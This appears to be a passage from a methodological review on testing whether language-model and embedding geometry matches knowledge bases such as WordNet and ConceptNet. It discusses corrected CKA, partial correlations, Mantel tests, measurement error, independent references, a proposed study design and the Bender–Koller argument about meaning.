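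The correction also helped in a larger test. Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on a smaller set of pictures, and counted how many pairs were significantly more similar than random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of the pairs, depending on how the random networks were made, while corrected CKA identified all of them. In the last two blocks, neither version identified any.

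Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on data in four languages and expected it to change less when the data were more like English. The rank correlation between CKA and similarity to English was −0.36 before correction and 0.92 after, but four languages are a small sample.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs' influence may not be simply additive, especially in deep layers, where the correction helped least. Detection in those layers improved when they subtracted the previous layer's similarity table instead, but this also discards what the earlier layers contributed.

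The published regression has no constant term, which also causes a problem when the method is applied to distances. The omission is harmless for centred similarity tables, whose entries average zero, but distances are always positive. In the earlier example, a single text statistic produces a correlation of 0.42. If all three lists are distances with a spread of 20% of their mean, subtracting without a constant leaves a correlation of about 0.16, when it should be zero. Adding a constant to the regression solves this.

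### Which matrix to subtract

An embedding and a knowledge graph have no shared pictures, so the analyst has to choose a matrix that represents what they do share. The main candidates remove different things:

| Matrix to subtract | Explanation it tests | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in log frequency | Words of similar frequency are close in both sources | All effects of co-occurrence |
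| PMI of each pair | Words that appear together are close in both sources | Effects of shared neighbours, as with *sofa* and *couch* |
| Static-embedding similarity | Words with similar neighbours are close in both sources | Word order, sentence context and patterns that the static embedding missed |

Static-embedding similarity is usually the strongest of the three controls, because it includes indirect effects of co-occurrence, such as the effect of the seasonal words that kept the months in a circle. Subtracting it suits reading (b) but not reading (a). It also makes little sense if the embedding under test is static, because subtracting GloVe similarity from word2vec similarity removes most of the structure being tested.

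The choice of corpus matters as much as the choice of statistic. Vectors trained on news, for example, may miss patterns in the web text used to train a recent language model. Ideally, the counts should come from the model's training text, as in Merullo and colleagues' study, or from the text used to build the knowledge base.

### Symmetries that the correction leaves in place

Subtracting a shared matrix can also leave differences that are unrelated to what two representations contain. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives the example of four artificial neurons that respond to positions on a circle, each covering half of it. Rotating all four preferred positions by the same angle doesn't affect how accurately a later layer can recover the position. But the similarity between two positions a quarter-turn apart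 varies between 0 and 0.5, depending on the angle.

Cui and colleagues' method can't correct this because it subtracts the same multiple of the same input table from both versions, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. The effect also appeared in networks trained to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten character. Networks had lower CKA with each other when their preferred angles differed more (a correlation of −0.91), though the angle made no clear difference to how well they reproduced the pictures.

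This error makes equivalent representations look different, so it can't explain a match that survives correction. But it makes a low corrected score weak evidence that two sources organise concepts differently. Months and other cyclic concepts are the most obvious candidates for such an error. In Karkada and colleagues' idealised static embedding, moving every month one place around the circle only rotates the vectors, which leaves all distances unchanged. The same shift may not preserve distances in the hidden layers of a language model.

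### Pairs that share words

Because pairs that share a word are not independent, all these correlations vary much more by chance than the number of pairs suggests.

Treating the distances between words as independent data points can greatly overstate the significance of a correlation between two sources. As an extreme case, suppose that each word has its own "remoteness", and that the distance between two words is the sum of their remoteness values. Suppose the same holds in the other source, with unrelated values. The correlation between the two lists of distances then exactly equals the correlation between the two lists of remoteness values. With 50 words, there are 1,225 distances but only 50 independent data points. If the distances are treated as independent, any correlation beyond ±0.056 counts as significant at the 5% level. The correct cut-off is ±0.28, and the mistaken test would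 find a significant link between unrelated sources about 70% of the time.

Cui and colleagues checked for this dependence with the Durbin–Watson test, which compares each residual with the next one in the list, and found no problem. That result applies to the pictures and networks they studied. Words could easily behave differently, since hub words are close to many other words.

The usual solution is a matrix permutation test, which ecologists call the Mantel test. It shuffles the words in one matrix, moving each word's row and column together, and recalculates the correlation after each shuffle. All the distances that involve *dog* therefore move together, and the shuffled correlations vary as much as they should.

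The test assumes that every assignment of labels would be equally likely if there were no link. This assumption fails when the words come in groups. A list of 50 words in five sets of ten near-synonyms behaves more like five data points than 50, so shuffling the words one by one makes chance matches look rarer than they are. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped items. Shuffling whole groups tests whether the two sources arrange the groups alike, while shuffling within groups tests whether they also agree on the placement of individual words within the groups. In the four-word example, swapping *dog* with *cat* or *car* with *truck* leaves the path lengths unchanged, so every shuffle within groups gives 0.83. The match therefore reflects only the division between animals and vehicles.

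Partial correlations are harder to test than simple ones. Shuffling the knowledge base also breaks its link with the control matrix, so the shuffled scores show what to expect if the knowledge base were unrelated to text statistics. The test should instead show what to expect if text statistics were the only link between the knowledge base and the embeddings. Shuffling the residuals comes closer to this but doesn't correct for grouping among the items. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2013) showed that partial Mantel tests are nearly as biased as simple ones when both variables are spatially structured, contrary to what many biologists believed.

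### Measurement error in the control

A noisy control can leave a partial correlation significantly above zero even when the two sources have no further link. In the example with one shared statistic, the statistic's correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 with the two sources account for all of the 0.42 correlation between them. Suppose the analyst's measurement of the statistic has a reliability of 0.7, meaning 30% of its variance is noise.

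Noise lowers both correlations by a factor of √0.7, to 0.586 and 0.502. The partial correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.42 - 0.586 \times 0.502}{\sqrt{(1-0.586^2)(1-0.502^2)}} \approx 0.18$$

An analyst might interpret the remaining correlation of 0.18 as evidence that the embedding contains knowledge beyond text statistics, when it comes entirely from the part of the text statistic that the noisy measurement missed. Raising the measurement's reliability to 0.9 would reduce this error to 0.07, and lowering it to 0.5 would increase the error to 0.27.

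A larger word list makes the spurious 0.18 look *more* significant, because it narrows the range of chance scores around zero. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) make this point about psychology in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. In their simulations, regressions often falsely showed that one measure predicted an outcome beyond another, and the rate of false findings approached 100% in some cases with large samples and moderate reliability. They recommend structural equation models, which represent the true variable separately from its noisy measurements.

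A simpler correction is to estimate the reliability of the PMI values and adjust the correlations. The analyst splits the corpus in half and computes the PMI of each pair in both halves. If the two sets of values correlate at 0.54, a standard formula gives a reliability of 0.70 for the full corpus. Dividing the two correlations by √0.7 restores them to 0.7 and 0.6, and the partial correlation returns to zero. The estimate needs to be accurate, because using 0.8 instead of 0.7 would leave a spurious partial correlation of 0.08.

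Splitting the corpus detects random noise, but not a systematic mismatch between the corpus and the text that shaped the sources. Counts from Wikipedia could be almost identical in both halves and still be a poor measure of co-occurrence on the wider web. Splitting also misses a poor choice of window, such as counting neighbours within two words when the model learned from whole paragraphs. A small positive partial correlation is therefore weak evidence for reading (b), even after adjustment.

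Noise can also hide a real link. Suppose that 90% of the variance in the embedding's distances is repeatable from one training run to another. If a text statistic accounts for 49% of the variance, 51% remains. Noise makes up 10 points of that, so the reliability of the residuals is 80%. If the statistic accounts for 81%, their reliability falls to 47%. A partial correlation near zero might then mean only that little signal was left.

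Neuroscientists allow for this by reporting a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest agreement that the reliability of the data permits. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, show why the ceiling and the agreement need to be reported together. They trained a network to make different people's brain recordings more alike. As they increased the weight on this goal, agreement fell from 0.153 to 0.135. The ceiling fell further, so the gap between the two shrank by 0.057, which looked like progress.

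### Static embeddings and scrambled contexts as baselines

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared how language models from six families represent about 300 words. They placed each word in short prompts, such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of" followed by the word, and compared the models' vectors using a version of CKA that corrects for chance. As baselines, they compared the language models with the static embeddings word2vec and GloVe, and compared the language models with each other after randomly rearranging the words of the prompts.

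The language models matched each other much better with normal prompts than with scrambled ones, and much better than they matched either static embedding. The gap between normal and scrambled prompts widened in deeper layers. Hu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence statistics can't account for the geometry the models share.

The comparison with static embeddings doesn't establish this, because it only compares scores and doesn't subtract anything. Suppose two language models have only web co-occurrence statistics in common and each correlates 0.9 with them, while a static embedding trained on news correlates 0.7 with them. The language models then correlate 0.81 with each other but only 0.63 with the static embedding. Even subtracting the static similarities would leave a partial correlation of 0.68 between the language models, because the static similarities are an imperfect measure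 of the web statistics.

The scrambled prompts are better evidence because they contain the same words as the originals, so the drop in similarity must come from word order. A fixed vector for each word can't produce that difference. The models therefore share some sensitivity to sentence context, which supports one version of reading (b). But they could all have learned it from the same text, and the three Ministral models in the study are more directly connected, since Mistral derived them from a single larger model.

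The reported significance (p < 0.0001) is also hard to interpret because each model appears in several pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The same problem arises when word pairs share a word. The differences between conditions are large enough that this probably doesn't change their ranking.

Comparisons with knowledge bases should also report how well a static embedding such as GloVe matches the same graph on the same words. If GloVe scored nearly as high as a large language model, there would be little reason to attribute the larger model's match to anything it had learned beyond co-occurrence. A large gap would be harder to interpret, for the reasons just given.

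### Rival matrices in a study of expert structure

Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, used partial RSA to control for several rival explanations. They took posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 about mental health and 11 about other subjects, such as personal finance and fitness. They averaged the embeddings of each community's posts and computed the distances between these averages. For the expert structure, two annotators recorded which of 14 symptoms characterized each mental health community, and the distance between two communities depended on how many symptoms they shared. The other 11 communities had no symptoms by definition.

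With the smaller of two Qwen3 embedding models, the rank correlation with the expert matrix was 0.703. Much of this could reflect the division between mental health and everything else, because a matrix that recorded only that division correlated 0.71 with the expert matrix. Controlling for the division lowered the correlation to 0.567. Zhu and colleagues also repeated the comparison with only the 17 mental-health communities, where the division can't matter, and got 0.541. This control is more convincing because it doesn't rely on a regression to remove the division completely. The range they give for this figure, 0.40 to 0.66, accounts for uncertainty from the sampling of posts but not from the choice of communities, of which there were only 17.

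They then controlled for four other matrices, one at a time.

| Control matrix | Correlation with the embedding | Match with the expert matrix after control |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Writing style | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Emotional and social vocabulary | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Topics | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Emotional tone and writing style explain little of the match. Topics explain more, but it is unclear how to interpret the remaining 0.42. People with depression write about sleep and tiredness because these are symptoms, so symptoms affect the embedding partly through topics, and controlling for topics is over-adjustment for reading (a). Zhu and colleagues also fitted the topic model separately in each embedding space, so the control matrix is partly a product of the embedding it is supposed to test.

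Some of the figures are also inconsistent with the usual formula for a partial correlation. After Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model to tell the communities apart, its correlation was 0.758 with the expert matrix and 0.59 with the topic matrix. Given those values, the partial correlation must be at least 0.59, regardless of how topics and symptoms are related, but the paper reports 0.47. Most of the other reported partial correlations are also too low, though usually by less. If the raw correlations are correct, the true partial correlations are higher than reported, so the error wouldn't undermine the claim that some of the match remains after controlling for topic. But it does make the sizes of the reductions unreliable.

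A bigger problem for reading (c) is how the annotators built the expert matrix. They could mark a symptom as characteristic of a community if it appeared in the standard diagnostic manual, a research framework, or the community's own description or rules. The posts and the expert matrix can therefore share an origin in what each community says about itself. The two annotators agreed on 94% of the entries, but both worked from the same sources, so their agreement doesn't make the matrix independent of the communities. None of the four control matrices measures this connection. Removing it would require recoding the symptoms without using the communities' own words.

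## Tests that change the origin of the data

Unlike regression, collecting the data again from a different source can remove a link that nobody has measured, such as the one in the Reddit study. An analyst can replace the knowledge base with a reference that has a different history, compare parts of one knowledge base that came from different places, or train a model on text chosen for the purpose.

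Each test rules out some of the five routes to a shared origin (extraction, inclusion, mixing, common recipe and model authorship) but not others. Even a test that rules out all five usually leaves an earlier common cause, because the people who supply the new reference speak the same languages as the people who wrote the models' training text.

### Word associations and sensory ratings

*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) shows why an outside reference matters. It tested seven language models, under three scoring rules, on a game of giving hints about hidden objects. The models' choices depended reliably on the objects in all 21 combinations of model and rule, but in eight of them the choices scored no differently from random picks on the scale the game was built to measure.

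Huynh judges a reference by where its data came from, not by its format. One of the study's sources gives each object a vector of 66 numbers, as a text embedding might. It qualifies because an algorithm fitted the numbers to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, rather than to text.

Word-association norms also pass this test. In the Small World of Words project, people see a cue word and give the first three words that come to mind. The English data come from more than 90,000 people, with about 100 answering each cue, according to *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026). *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) reports 868,814 responses to 5,877 German cues. Participants don't copy their answers from a text, which rules out extraction,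 and a language model would learn little from a table of response counts even if a web crawl picked it up.

Text and language models can still influence the data when researchers process the responses. Aeschbach and colleagues accepted an unfamiliar spelling if German Wikipedia had an article under that title, and had a language model correct the last 2.83% of responses. In a test, the model agreed with human correctors only 66% of the time. They published the raw responses, so an analyst can undo these corrections. They also turned the norms into vectors by computing positive PMI and compressing the table, so a match with text embeddings could again come from a common recipe. An analyst can avoid this by using the response counts directly.

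The choice of cues also matters. The German project chose its first cues partly for their high frequency and later added common responses as cues. The English list grew in a similar way from older norms, which Huynh gives as the reason for a surplus of natural kinds in the study's vocabulary. Only about two-thirds of the object concepts Huynh considered had a matching cue.

Association norms do not rule out co-occurrence as an explanation. Church and Bian (2021), in *Data Collection vs. Knowledge Graph Completion*, reproduce correlations between pair statistics from text and norms of association and relatedness. The correlation was 0.35 with 10 million words of the British National Corpus, 0.53 with 100 million, and 0.56 with a billion words of web pages. People may answer *dog* with *bark* because dogs bark or because they have often heard the two words together. A match between an embedding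 and the norms therefore supports reading (b) only if the test controls for co-occurrence.

Language models can also do the word association task, so there is a growing risk that a model, rather than people, produced the responses in a set of association norms. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which the models' responses were less varied than people's and corresponded less well to how fast people recognise words. But networks built from the models' responses predicted human relatedness ratings nearly as well as networks built from people's responses. A good match with human ratings therefore can't show that people produced a set of norms. That requires a record of how the norms were collected.

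Sensorimotor norms record how strongly people associate a word with each of the senses and with bodily movements. The ratings can serve directly as coordinates, without PMI or compression. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* collected them for ambiguous English words in context. Combining differences in the ratings with distances from language models predicted human judgements about two uses of a word better than using either alone. The ratings therefore contain information that those text-based distances miss, which makes them a demanding reference to compare text embeddings against.

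They aren't free of language, though. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, point out that people can acquire concepts from language alone, including from patterns of co-occurrence. For example, someone who has never touched a walrus can still rate how it feels to the touch. Showing people pictures may not remove the influence of language. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that similarity judgements in vision and in language have much the same structure, and that representations from language models fit that structure best. The structure might be shared because both kinds of judgement reflect the world, or it might be shared because people apply verbal categories to what they see.

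Some ratings are also too noisy to use. Huynh divided the spread of ratings for the same object by the spread between objects and got 0.38 for whether an object is man-made, but 3.53 for how arousing it is. If an embedding fails to match the arousal ratings, noise in those ratings may well be the reason.

### Colexification networks

Languages differ in which meanings share a word. German *böse* can mean "evil" or "angry", and in Yaqui, a language of Mexico and Arizona, one word means "tree" and "forest". Linguists call this sharing *colexification*. If many unrelated languages use one word for the same two meanings, the meanings are probably close for reasons that have little to do with English text.

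In *Partial Colexifications Improve Concept Embeddings*, Rubehn and List (2025) built networks from word lists for 329 language varieties and 1,310 concepts. The weight of the edge between two concepts is the number of language families in which they share a word. They built other networks from partial matches, such as a word for *bark* that contains the word for *tree*. They then trained graph embeddings and compared them with fastText, a static text embedding, in nine languages.

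| Task | Best colexification vectors | fastText, average | fastText, best language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings (rank correlation) | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Recorded changes of meaning (accuracy) | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| English word associations (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on the last two tasks. The similarity ratings are averages over 12 languages, which may favour a network built from many languages. Rubehn and List also cut the fastText vectors from 300 dimensions to 128, which could have reduced their accuracy. Still, the gap in similarity scores is large, so the networks evidently contain information that is hard to get from static text vectors.

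The word lists rule out extraction from running text, mixing and model authorship as explanations. Inclusion remains possible in principle because the lists are on the web, but a list of translations for *tree* is a tiny part of a model's training text about trees. The common recipe is harder to rule out, because one of the graph embeddings, Node2Vec, runs word2vec on random walks through the network. But path length in the network of full matches doesn't use vectors, so the common recipe can't have produced its correlation of −0.60 with the similarity ratings (shorter paths went with higher ratings).

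Rubehn and List compared both kinds of vector with outside data, not with each other. An analyst who compares them directly should first remove English and its close relatives from the network, because when one English word covers two concepts, both get the same static vector and the match is automatic. A match with the remaining languages would be fairly good evidence for reading (c), that the agreement is separate evidence, at least for basic concepts. The remaining common cause would mostly be the world and the way people in general think about it.

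### Vision models and ImageNet's categories

Models trained only on pictures can still share an origin with WordNet, so they may not rule out more shared origins than human ratings do. They never read a dictionary or a list of triples, but many were trained on ImageNet, whose link to WordNet goes beyond the names of its categories.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes 14,197,122 pictures filed under 21,841 WordNet entries. To find pictures for an entry, the dataset's makers typed its WordNet synonyms into search engines. They also added the word for a broader category if it appeared in the entry's definition, so they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". Workers then read the definition, with a link to Wikipedia, and decided which pictures fitted.

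A model trained to predict ImageNet's labels learns WordNet's categories directly, so testing it against WordNet is much like testing retrofitted vectors against the graph used to retrofit them.

Models that learn without labels have a weaker link. The model in *DINOv2* (2023) trained on web pictures chosen for their similarity to pictures in several collections, including ImageNet, and the network that measured the similarity had also trained on ImageNet. Its successor, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), drew its training data from a pool of about 17 billion Instagram pictures, but one training batch in ten came entirely from ImageNet's 1,000-category subset. With 4,096 pictures per batch and a million batches, the model would have processed each of that subset's 1.28 million pictures about 320 times, compared with about twice for a typical Instagram picture in the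 training set. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) criticises both models for relying on benchmark pictures and proposes training on data with minimal curation.

Models trained on captions can also depend on WordNet. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) explains that the makers of MetaCLIP selected its captioned pictures using search terms from WordNet and Wikipedia.

Siméoni and colleagues trained the same kind of model on different picture collections and had it classify ImageNet pictures by their nearest labelled neighbours. Accuracy was 80.1% after training on the raw Instagram pictures and 84.6% after training on the full mixture, which included ImageNet. A model can therefore separate most of WordNet's visual categories without training on pictures chosen through WordNet. However, WordNet still determined the test categories, and the experiment didn't test whether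 the distances between categories follow WordNet's hierarchy.

### Word meaning in picture-only models

Pictures often contain writing, so a picture-only model might learn something about words. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested this with 1,481 words and names and 80 made-up words. They printed each one on the same 96 photographs, none of which contained other text. For each resulting picture, they took the model's vector and subtracted its vector for the same picture with the letters scrambled into a textured patch. They averaged these differences over the photographs to get one vector per word, then subtracted the average for the whole vocabulary.

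Their most useful control is a network with random parameters. It has learned nothing about language, so any similarity it finds between printed words must come from the shapes of the words. For a third of the words tested, its ten nearest neighbours included a word that differs by one letter, such as *touch* for *torch*. The table shows how well it and some of the other models captured meaning.

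| Model | Noun neighbours in the same category | Capital in a country's ten nearest | Synonym in a word's ten nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B (pictures) | 30.8% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| DINOv2-G (pictures) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| MAE-H (pictures) | 18.0% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| CLIP-B (pictures and captions) | 29.7% | 55.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (text) | 71.1% | 96.7% | 74.0% |
| Untrained network | 18.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
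| Guessing | 16.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The two largest DINOv3 models clearly learned something about meaning, though much less than the text model did. A smaller DINOv3 model showed the same pattern more weakly, and the other eight picture-only models did about as well as the untrained network.

Pictures chosen through ImageNet are unlikely to be the whole explanation. MAE and DINOv2 also learned from such pictures and did no better than the untrained network. A collection sorted by kinds of object also seems unlikely to teach a model to pair *Germany* with *Berlin*.

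Writing inside the training pictures is a more likely source. An Instagram post might show both names on a map or a poster, so the model could learn from word co-occurrence in pixels instead of text. Gjølbye and colleagues leave the source unresolved. Training the same model without any pictures that contain writing would test this explanation directly.

Their comparison with text models shows why the untrained network matters. The large DINOv3 models shared 12–14% of each word's ten nearest neighbours with the text models, compared with 0.6% expected by chance. But models trained only on pictures, with no detectable encoding of meaning, shared up to 5%, probably because related words sometimes look alike. CKA was even less reliable, giving MAE-H a score of 0.54 against SigLIP2-B, an image model trained with captions, and DINOv3-7B only 0.48. Both image models in each of these comparisons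 received the same printed letters.

The word lists also depend on WordNet and language models, since most of the vocabulary came from WordNet and a language model proposed synonym pairs and some of the nouns. The country–capital pairs are less affected, because a country's capital is a political fact that doesn't depend on how WordNet arranges concepts.

Li and colleagues avoided ImageNet's categories at the comparison stage by using a separate set of pictures for 1,690 nouns, verbs and adjectives. They fitted the rotation on nouns alone and tested it on the rest. With the label-free MAE and the language model OPT-30B, the right word was among the nearest 100 for 50.9% of adjectives and 49.5% of verbs, compared with less than 8% by guessing. This rules out extraction and mixing, and makes inclusion unlikely except through any writing in the pictures.

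### Splits by source and date

Switching to a different knowledge base also changes many other things, such as which concepts are covered. Splitting one knowledge base by source keeps more of them fixed. ConceptNet suits this because it records the source of each edge. If an embedding matches edges from Wiktionary much better than edges from volunteers and games, the model may have been trained on Wiktionary. If it matches both equally well, extraction and inclusion can't explain much of the match.

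The comparison is fair only if the groups contain similar relations. Speer and colleagues attribute relations such as *PartOf* and *UsedFor* to the volunteers and games, while dictionaries supply many synonyms. A text embedding will probably put *sofa* nearer to *couch* than to *sitting*, regardless of who recorded the edges.

The same fact can also end up on both sides of a split. Church and Bian found this in WN18RR, a WordNet benchmark whose makers had already removed one kind of duplicate. A third of its test set consists of 1,074 edges between derivationally related words, such as a verb and the noun formed from it. All of them also appear in reverse somewhere in the data, usually in the training set, so a program that reversed known edges would get 98% of them right. An analyst should therefore keep an edge and its reverse on the same side of the split, and drop any fact that two sources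 share.

Splitting the data by date can ensure that a model's training text doesn't include the knowledge base. Princeton began WordNet in 1985, for example, so text written before then can't contain it. Church and Bian estimate that finding associations between words requires at least 100 million words of text, so a small historical corpus wouldn't be enough.

The opposite approach uses facts added to a knowledge base after a model's training cut-off, but the training data may already include some of them. For example, an editor might add a statement to Wikidata in 2026 from a book published in 1990. The fact itself has to be new, and it must not be easy to infer. The genus of a newly described frog is easy to infer because it is the first word of the frog's two-part Latin name.

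Revised expert taxonomies avoid both problems. Suppose biologists use new DNA evidence to move some familiar animals to different branches, and the model was trained on text about the animals but not about the new arrangement. For each affected animal, the analyst picks one relative from the old branch and one from the new, and checks which is closer to the animal in the embedding. Only the cases where the two taxonomies disagree are informative, because most of any new taxonomy repeats the old one.

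If the embedding usually matches the old taxonomy, it probably reflects the older classification or the resemblances behind it. If it usually matches the new one, it reflects something about the animals that the earlier experts missed, which would strongly support (c). With 200 separate comparisons, the embedding would have to place the animal closer to its new relative at least 57% of the time to rule out guessing at the usual 5% level. The analyst would also need to check that nobody had proposed the new arrangement before the cut-off.

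### Altered corpora and invented taxonomies

Experiments that change one thing about the training text and leave the knowledge base alone can show what causes a match. The simplest example uses the scrambled copies of Wikipedia described earlier. More selective changes can test particular routes by which a match could arise.

An experimenter can test inclusion by removing every page that displays the knowledge base and training the model again. The experimenter should also train a second model with the same amount of other text removed at random, since less data alone could weaken the match. If inclusion explains the match, it should weaken most for rare words, which depend most on dictionary pages. An equally large drop for common words would need another explanation.

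Removing Wikipedia and Wikidata from the corpus rules out inclusion but only part of extraction, because paraphrases remain elsewhere. For example, a hundred other sites may repeat a fact that Wikidata took from Wikipedia.

Testing the effect of pair counts requires changing more than how often the studied words appear together. Karkada and colleagues found that the months stayed in a circle even without those counts, so the experimenter also has to change which other words appear near them. One way is to swap two words, such as *salmon* and *tulip*, everywhere except in sentences that state what kind of thing each is. *Salmon* then appears mostly among gardens and vases, while a few sentences still call it a fish. If the trained model places *salmon* near *rose*, the surrounding words had more influence, and if it places it near *trout*, the explicit statements did. Skip-gram should place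 it near *rose*, because it treats a definition as just a few more word pairs. The result for a language model is harder to predict and so more informative.

Invented words allow even more control. An experimenter can arrange 16 made-up nouns in a grid with four rows and four columns. Sentences of the form "a dax is a kind of wug" assign the words in each row to a category, while the rest of the corpus gives the words in each column a common topic. Of the 120 pairs of words, 24 share a row, 24 share a column and 72 share neither.

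Sharing a row and sharing a column have a correlation of −0.25, because no pair shares both. The geometry of a model that learned only topics would therefore have a correlation of −0.25 with the stated categories, rather than zero. If the model gave equal weight to topics and categories, its geometry would have a correlation of 0.61 with each. The experimenter can then vary how often the category sentences appear to find when the geometry begins to follow them.

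No existing knowledge base contains these invented words, which rules out extraction, inclusion, mixing and model authorship. Using plain distances also rules out the common recipe. The world can't be a common cause either, because daxes don't exist. However, the result only shows how a model *can* learn from text, and a small model trained on a simple artificial corpus may learn differently from a large one trained on the web.

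Experimenters can also add a source of data. Gjølbye and colleagues further trained ten of their picture-only models to match photographs with captions, excluding photographs with detectable writing. For one of the large DINOv3 models, tested with only four pictures per word, synonym retrieval rose from about 2% to 11%, or to 8% when the captions were spoken. The other nine models hardly changed. Adding language therefore strengthened the arrangement of words mainly in a model that already had one, though the authors can't tell whether the captions taught it new relations or made existing ones easier to detect.

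### A study design for ConceptNet

Combining a split by source with a change to the training text would separate several explanations for why text embeddings match ConceptNet:

1. *Sort the edges.* The analyst divides the English edges into three groups: volunteers and games, Wiktionary, and WordNet. Pairs linked in more than one group go, as do relations about word forms, such as *FormOf* and *DerivedFrom*, which could match because of spelling.
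2. *Choose the words.* Only words with at least three edges in every group stay in. The analyst then samples equal numbers of edges from each group, matching the types of relation as closely as possible.
3. *Prepare three corpora.* The first is a web corpus of at least 100 million words. The second leaves out Wiktionary, WordNet, ConceptNet and sites that copy them. The third leaves out the same amount of other text, chosen at random.
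4. *Train the models.* Skip-gram and a small language model each train on every corpus, with five different random starts.
5. *Score the match.* For each linked pair, the analyst finds an unlinked pair with similar word frequencies. The score is the percentage of cases in which the linked pair is closer in the embedding, so guessing gives 50%.
6. *Control for word statistics.* For the language model, the analyst repeats the scoring with unlinked pairs that also have similar PMI and similar closeness in the skip-gram vectors from the same corpus.

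The design uses neither Numberbatch nor any other graph embedding, which closes mixing and the common recipe. Each remaining explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model read the dictionaries | Scores for Wiktionary and WordNet edges fall when the dictionary pages go, most of all for rare words; the volunteers' score stays the same |
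| Word statistics produce the match | All three scores survive the removal, but fall to about 50% in step 6 |
| The language model learned more than these statistics | Its scores stay well above 50% in step 6, including for the volunteers' edges |
| The groups contain different relations | Gaps between the groups shrink as the relations are matched more closely |

Several of these explanations could each account for part of the match. Suppose the scores came out as follows (the numbers are invented):

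| Corpus | Wiktionary edges | Volunteers' edges |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80% | 72% |
| Random text removed | 79% | 71% |
| Dictionary pages removed | 74% | 71% |

Removing the dictionary pages lowers the score for the Wiktionary edges five points more than removing random text does, while for the volunteers' edges the two removals have the same effect. With random text removed, the Wiktionary score is 29 points above guessing, so the dictionary pages account for about a sixth of that margin. The remaining three-point gap between the groups must have another explanation, such as a difference in relations that the matching did not control for.

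With 2,000 linked pairs, each score would have a standard error of about one percentage point if the pairs were independent. But many pairs share a word, so the analyst should estimate the error by resampling words instead of pairs.

The WordNet edges help separate two of the routes, extraction and inclusion. These overlap for Wiktionary, because the model may have read the same pages that ConceptNet took its edges from. WordNet's makers took little from text, so a drop in the WordNet score after the removal would point to inclusion alone.

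Step 6 is the weakest part, because a score of 52% or 53% after matching could easily come from word statistics that the skip-gram vectors miss. The design also can't separate what the volunteers know about cars from how English speakers usually talk about them. Scoring the same models against a colexification network built without English would help separate the two, but such networks cover only about a thousand basic concepts.

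## Whether a shared origin rules out knowledge

Suppose a student learns chemistry from one textbook, and the teacher writes the exam and its answer key from the same book. The student scores 90 out of 100. The student can still know chemistry despite the shared source, because studying a reliable textbook is an ordinary way to learn it. But the score isn't evidence that the book is accurate. The student would get 90 whether the book had five errors or fifty, because the student's answers and the key would contain the same errors.

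The student's mark is enough to support reading (a), that the relations are readable from the embedding, even though the student and the answer key rely on the same book. Reading (b) concerns how the student got the mark. A student who understood nothing might pick whichever answer has words that the book often prints near the words in the question. Detecting this requires different questions, but it doesn't matter who writes them. Reading (c), that the agreement is separate evidence, fails for this exam however well the student understands chemistry, because it requires an answer key based on laboratory results instead of the book.

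Christiansen and colleagues could therefore be right that language models have some understanding even if (c) is false. Their conclusion requires something closer to (b), an account of what understanding a word involves, and evidence that the models use the relations they have learned.

### The octopus and the dictionary

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no system can learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to achieve. These intents concern something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A model that learns only by predicting text is given expressions without their intents.

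In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and poses as one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words *bear* and *stick* with the things they refer to.

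If this argument is right, it undermines the comparison with knowledge bases more thoroughly than a shared origin does. Bender and Koller cite Stevan Harnad's point that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. WordNet and ConceptNet are like that dictionary, since they mostly connect words to other words. Even a perfect match with a knowledge base of independent origin would then show only that two systems of symbols have the same structure.

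The main weakness of the argument is that text contains more than Bender and Koller assume. They say that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, couldn't learn what a program does when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which pair an input with the expected output. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if a human developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This reply seems weak, because the tests are part of the text, and a model has to predict the expected outputs to predict that text well, whether or not anyone has told it what a unit test is.

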